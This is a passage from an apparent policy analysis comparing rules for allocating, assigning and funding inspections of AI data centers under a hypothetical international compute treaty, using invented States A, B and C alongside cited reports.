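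The frequency rule is meant to give equal capacity equal scrutiny. Inspectors come because of what the chips can do, so supporters of this rule would say a state with 33 times as many chips should expect more visits. They could also point out that under the quota, a company in State C would get 12 times as many visits per site as one in State A, only because its neighbors had built fewer data centers.

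New START set the same limits on deployed weapons for both countries, so equal inspection quotas also meant roughly equal scrutiny. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a less encouraging precedent for states with little computing power, because it requires IAEA safeguards in states without nuclear weapons but not in the five it recognizes as nuclear powers. Equal quotas for AI data centers would not exempt the states with the most computing power, but those states would receive the least scrutiny relative to their size.

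Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have said which rule it prefers, so we have to infer their preferences from their interests. If each country received 18 visits, inspectors would make one visit per 800,000 H100-equivalents in the United States and one per 110,000 in China. The United States would therefore have reason to defend equal quotas, and China would have reason to ask for visits in proportion to capacity. Small states might like the principle of sovereign equality less once they compared how many visits they would receive under each rule. Under the frequency rule, State C would receive 8 visits instead of the quota's 18, while inspectors would watch State A far more closely.

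China might still prefer fewer visits. Inspectors at Horinger could learn how well Huawei's chips perform in practice and how many are out of service. With fewer large sites, China would also reveal more of its national capacity each time it opened one to inspectors.

As with single sites, the case for matching visits to capacity is stronger when the compute threshold is high. If all of State C's sites worked together at 40 percent of nominal speed, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about two hours, so the state's small share of the world's chips would offer little assurance. They would need 80 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, while State A's sites would need less than three days.

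### Why the leading state might accept more visits

State A would gain from the frequency rule because it requires 27 visits in State B, while the quota allows up to 18. But State A would have to accept 196 more visits at home. That looks like a poor trade unless State B would otherwise refuse to sign, or would keep building chips and training models because it feared what State A was doing.

A state with more computing power might accept the trade if it wanted the treaty to last. State B has to worry about 12 million H100-equivalents in State A, and State A about only 1.24 million declared ones in State B. If State B left the treaty because it couldn't verify State A's compliance, State A would lose its ability to inspect State B.

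Opponents in a legislature could easily argue for refusing, since foreigners would inspect the country 214 times a year and its own inspectors would make 27 visits in return. The country with the most computing power also has more secrets to lose. American policy groups already treat the US lead as something to protect. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) recommended building secure data centers with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to keep those countries from overtaking the United States in AI computing power. An inspection rule that seemed to endanger that lead would raise the same concern.

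The main fear of State A, the leader, may be undeclared chips in State B, which routine inspections are unlikely to find. Instead of asking for equal numbers of inspections, State A could accept more visits to its own declared sites if State B agreed to faster challenge inspections or gave up the right to block them. Each government would then get more access where it was most worried.

### Sites that foreign companies own or run

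These comparisons assume that a state's chips are on its own territory, but many are not. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2026), by Richardson of RAND, Yi and colleagues, uses data on 775 data center projects outside the United States. American companies operate 18 percent of the projects, but these account for 48 percent of the total investment value. Among projects described as having AI uses, the American share of the value rises to 56 percent. Projects operated by Chinese companies account for 5 percent of the value overall, though the figures probably understate their role because China publishes less.

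Under international law, the host state has jurisdiction over a foreign-operated data center because the building is on its territory, and the operator's home state has jurisdiction over its own companies abroad. Richardson and colleagues combine their figures with an estimate that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. Adding 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent gives 76 percent that American law might reach. If inspections were allocated by company instead of territory, the American share would rise by about two-fifths.

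This estimate is rough because the data end in the third quarter of 2024, investment is only a proxy for computing capacity, and 36 percent of the investment value had no known operator. A legal claim also does not establish control. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) makes the same point about the AI supply chain, where neither a company's headquarters nor the location of its operations establishes government control of the activity.

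Some sites involve even more parties. At Stargate UAE in the United Arab Emirates, the local company G42 owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI. At Sines in Portugal, Nscale owns the chips and Microsoft uses them. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) describes a Malaysian site with an estimated 584,000 H100-equivalents, about seven times as many as Horinger. The owner of the Malaysian site's chips is unknown. Under a frequency rule based on territory, inspectors would visit the site 12 times a year, even if no Malaysian company owned any of the chips.

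Suppose a company from State A opens a site with 800,000 H100-equivalents in State C. The treaty could count it toward either state's total.

| Rule | If the site counts toward State C | If the site counts toward State A |
|---|---|---|
| Annual quota | It shares 18 visits with 5 other sites | It shares 18 visits with 60 other sites |
| Per-facility frequency rule | It gets 12 visits, and State C's total rises from 8 to 20 | It gets 12 visits, and State A's total rises from 214 to 226 |

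Under the frequency rule, the site gets 12 visits whichever state it counts toward, so the choice affects only which government has the larger total. Under the quota, the choice determines how closely inspectors can watch the site. Counting it toward State A would spread that state's 18 visits even more thinly. Counting it toward State C would let State B inspect the company's foreign site up to 18 times, in addition to 18 inspections at its sites at home.

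Assigning data centers to states by territory is the better default. Inspectors can identify the host from a map, while owners can use subsidiaries and customers can change every month. The host also has to let inspectors into the country. Richardson and colleagues expect the United States would probably have to negotiate any claims over American-run sites with the governments hosting them. But it seems unfair for State C to pay for 12 more visits because of a foreign company, so the company's home state could pay for them.

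The register should also name the chip owner, the operator and the main users. Epoch AI notes that current American export controls generally allow Chinese customers to rent computing power outside China, with some restrictions. If a Chinese developer trained a forbidden model in Malaysia on an American company's chips, inspectors would need all three names to know whom to question.

States outside the treaty are a bigger problem, because inspectors would have no right to enter them. The parties could forbid their companies from operating or renting covered chips in these states unless the host agreed to inspections, but that would give hosts considerable bargaining power. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that if much of America's AI infrastructure moves abroad, host states could use it as leverage in diplomatic disputes.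 A host could also threaten to put the company's home state in violation of the treaty by keeping inspectors out.

### Allies who share inspection rights

If more than two states join, allies can coordinate their inspections against a common rival. The effect depends on whether the treaty limits the inspections a state receives or those it carries out.

Suppose State A has nine allies, each the size of State C, and State B has none. If the treaty caps the inspections each state receives at 18 a year, State B's limit stays at 18 however many allies State A has, and State B can carry out up to 180 inspections across State A and its nine allies. If the treaty instead lets each party carry out 18 inspections a year in every other state, those ten states can together carry out up to 180 inspections in State B, while State B can carry out only 18 in each of them.

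An annual quota as defined here limits the inspections a state receives, so it protects an isolated state well. But a state's partners can use up its quota. If one of State B's partners asked for 10 of the 18 inspections and conducted them leniently, State A would have eight left. The treaty could reserve a share of each quota for states outside the host's alliances, but governments would then have to agree on who counted as an ally. It would be simpler to let an international inspectorate carry out the visits and give every party the same report.

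Allies could still coordinate by all sending the inspectorate tips about the same laboratory. Their agreement might look like independent evidence even if every tip came from one intelligence service. The inspectorate should ask where each tip came from and count tips that share a source as one. The per-facility frequency rule is less exposed to such coordination because it sets State B's 27 visits regardless of who wants them.

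Western governments may have more reason to act together in the future. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) has urged democracies to form partnerships that would let them dominate the AI supply chain together. China could respond by asking for such a group to be treated as one party with a shared inspection allowance, although no source records such a demand.

### Sharing the visits and the bill

A treaty could keep the total at 54 visits but divide them differently, instead of giving each of the three states 18. The table compares five ways to do this. Each percentage is the chance that inspectors would reach the one site in that state that is breaking the rules, if they chose sites at random and visited as many different ones as they could.

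| How the 54 visits are shared | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 18 (30%) | 18 (100%) | 18 (100%) |
| By computing capacity | 48 (80%) | 5 (33%) | 1 (20%) |
| Four each, the rest by capacity | 41 (68%) | 8 (53%) | 5 (100%) |
| By the square root of capacity | 36 (60%) | 12 (80%) | 6 (100%) |
| By number of sites | 41 (68%) | 10 (67%) | 3 (60%) |

Sharing visits strictly by capacity fixes the problem in State A but leaves State C with only one visit a year, so a government or company looking to hide a training run might choose State C. Guaranteeing every state at least four visits removes that weakness but takes seven visits away from State A. The square-root rule is also a reasonable compromise, since no state's chance falls below 60 percent. Sharing by number of sites gives the most even results, but operators could change their state's share by merging or splitting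 sites.

A minimum also has to be high enough for the number of sites. Four visits nearly cover State C's five sites, but a state with 50 small sites and little total capacity would need more. In a treaty with many small members, minimums could take up much of the inspectorate's time. With 100 members, a minimum of four visits each would require 400 visits before inspectors made any extra ones in the states with the most chips.

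The effect of a weighted quota on the two largest powers depends on whether it redistributes visits or adds them. If 36 visits were divided between the United States and China by computing capacity, the United States would receive about 32 and China about four. Washington would lose 14 of the 18 visits it could make in China under an equal split and accept 14 more at home, so it would have little reason to agree. If China instead still received 18 visits and the American number rose in proportion, the United States would receive about 130. Washington would then keep all its access to China, but the imbalance would be much more visible.

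If each state paid for the inspectors it sent abroad, the poorer states would have to pay for most of the inspections in State A or leave them undone. Sharing the costs would help with this. At the IAEA's pace, the frequency rule's 249 visits would take about 12 inspectors. If each inspector cost $1 million a year and the states divided the bill in proportion to computing capacity, State A would pay about $10.6 million, State B $1.1 million and State C $0.3 million.

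If State A paid 88 percent of the budget, it could stop inspections by withholding its money. The treaty could require each state to pay a year in advance so that inspectors could keep working during a dispute. Some objections to unequal visits concern secrecy or status, and money would do little to settle them. Although State A can easily afford to host 214 inspections, its government may still refuse to explain to its legislature why State B receives only 27.
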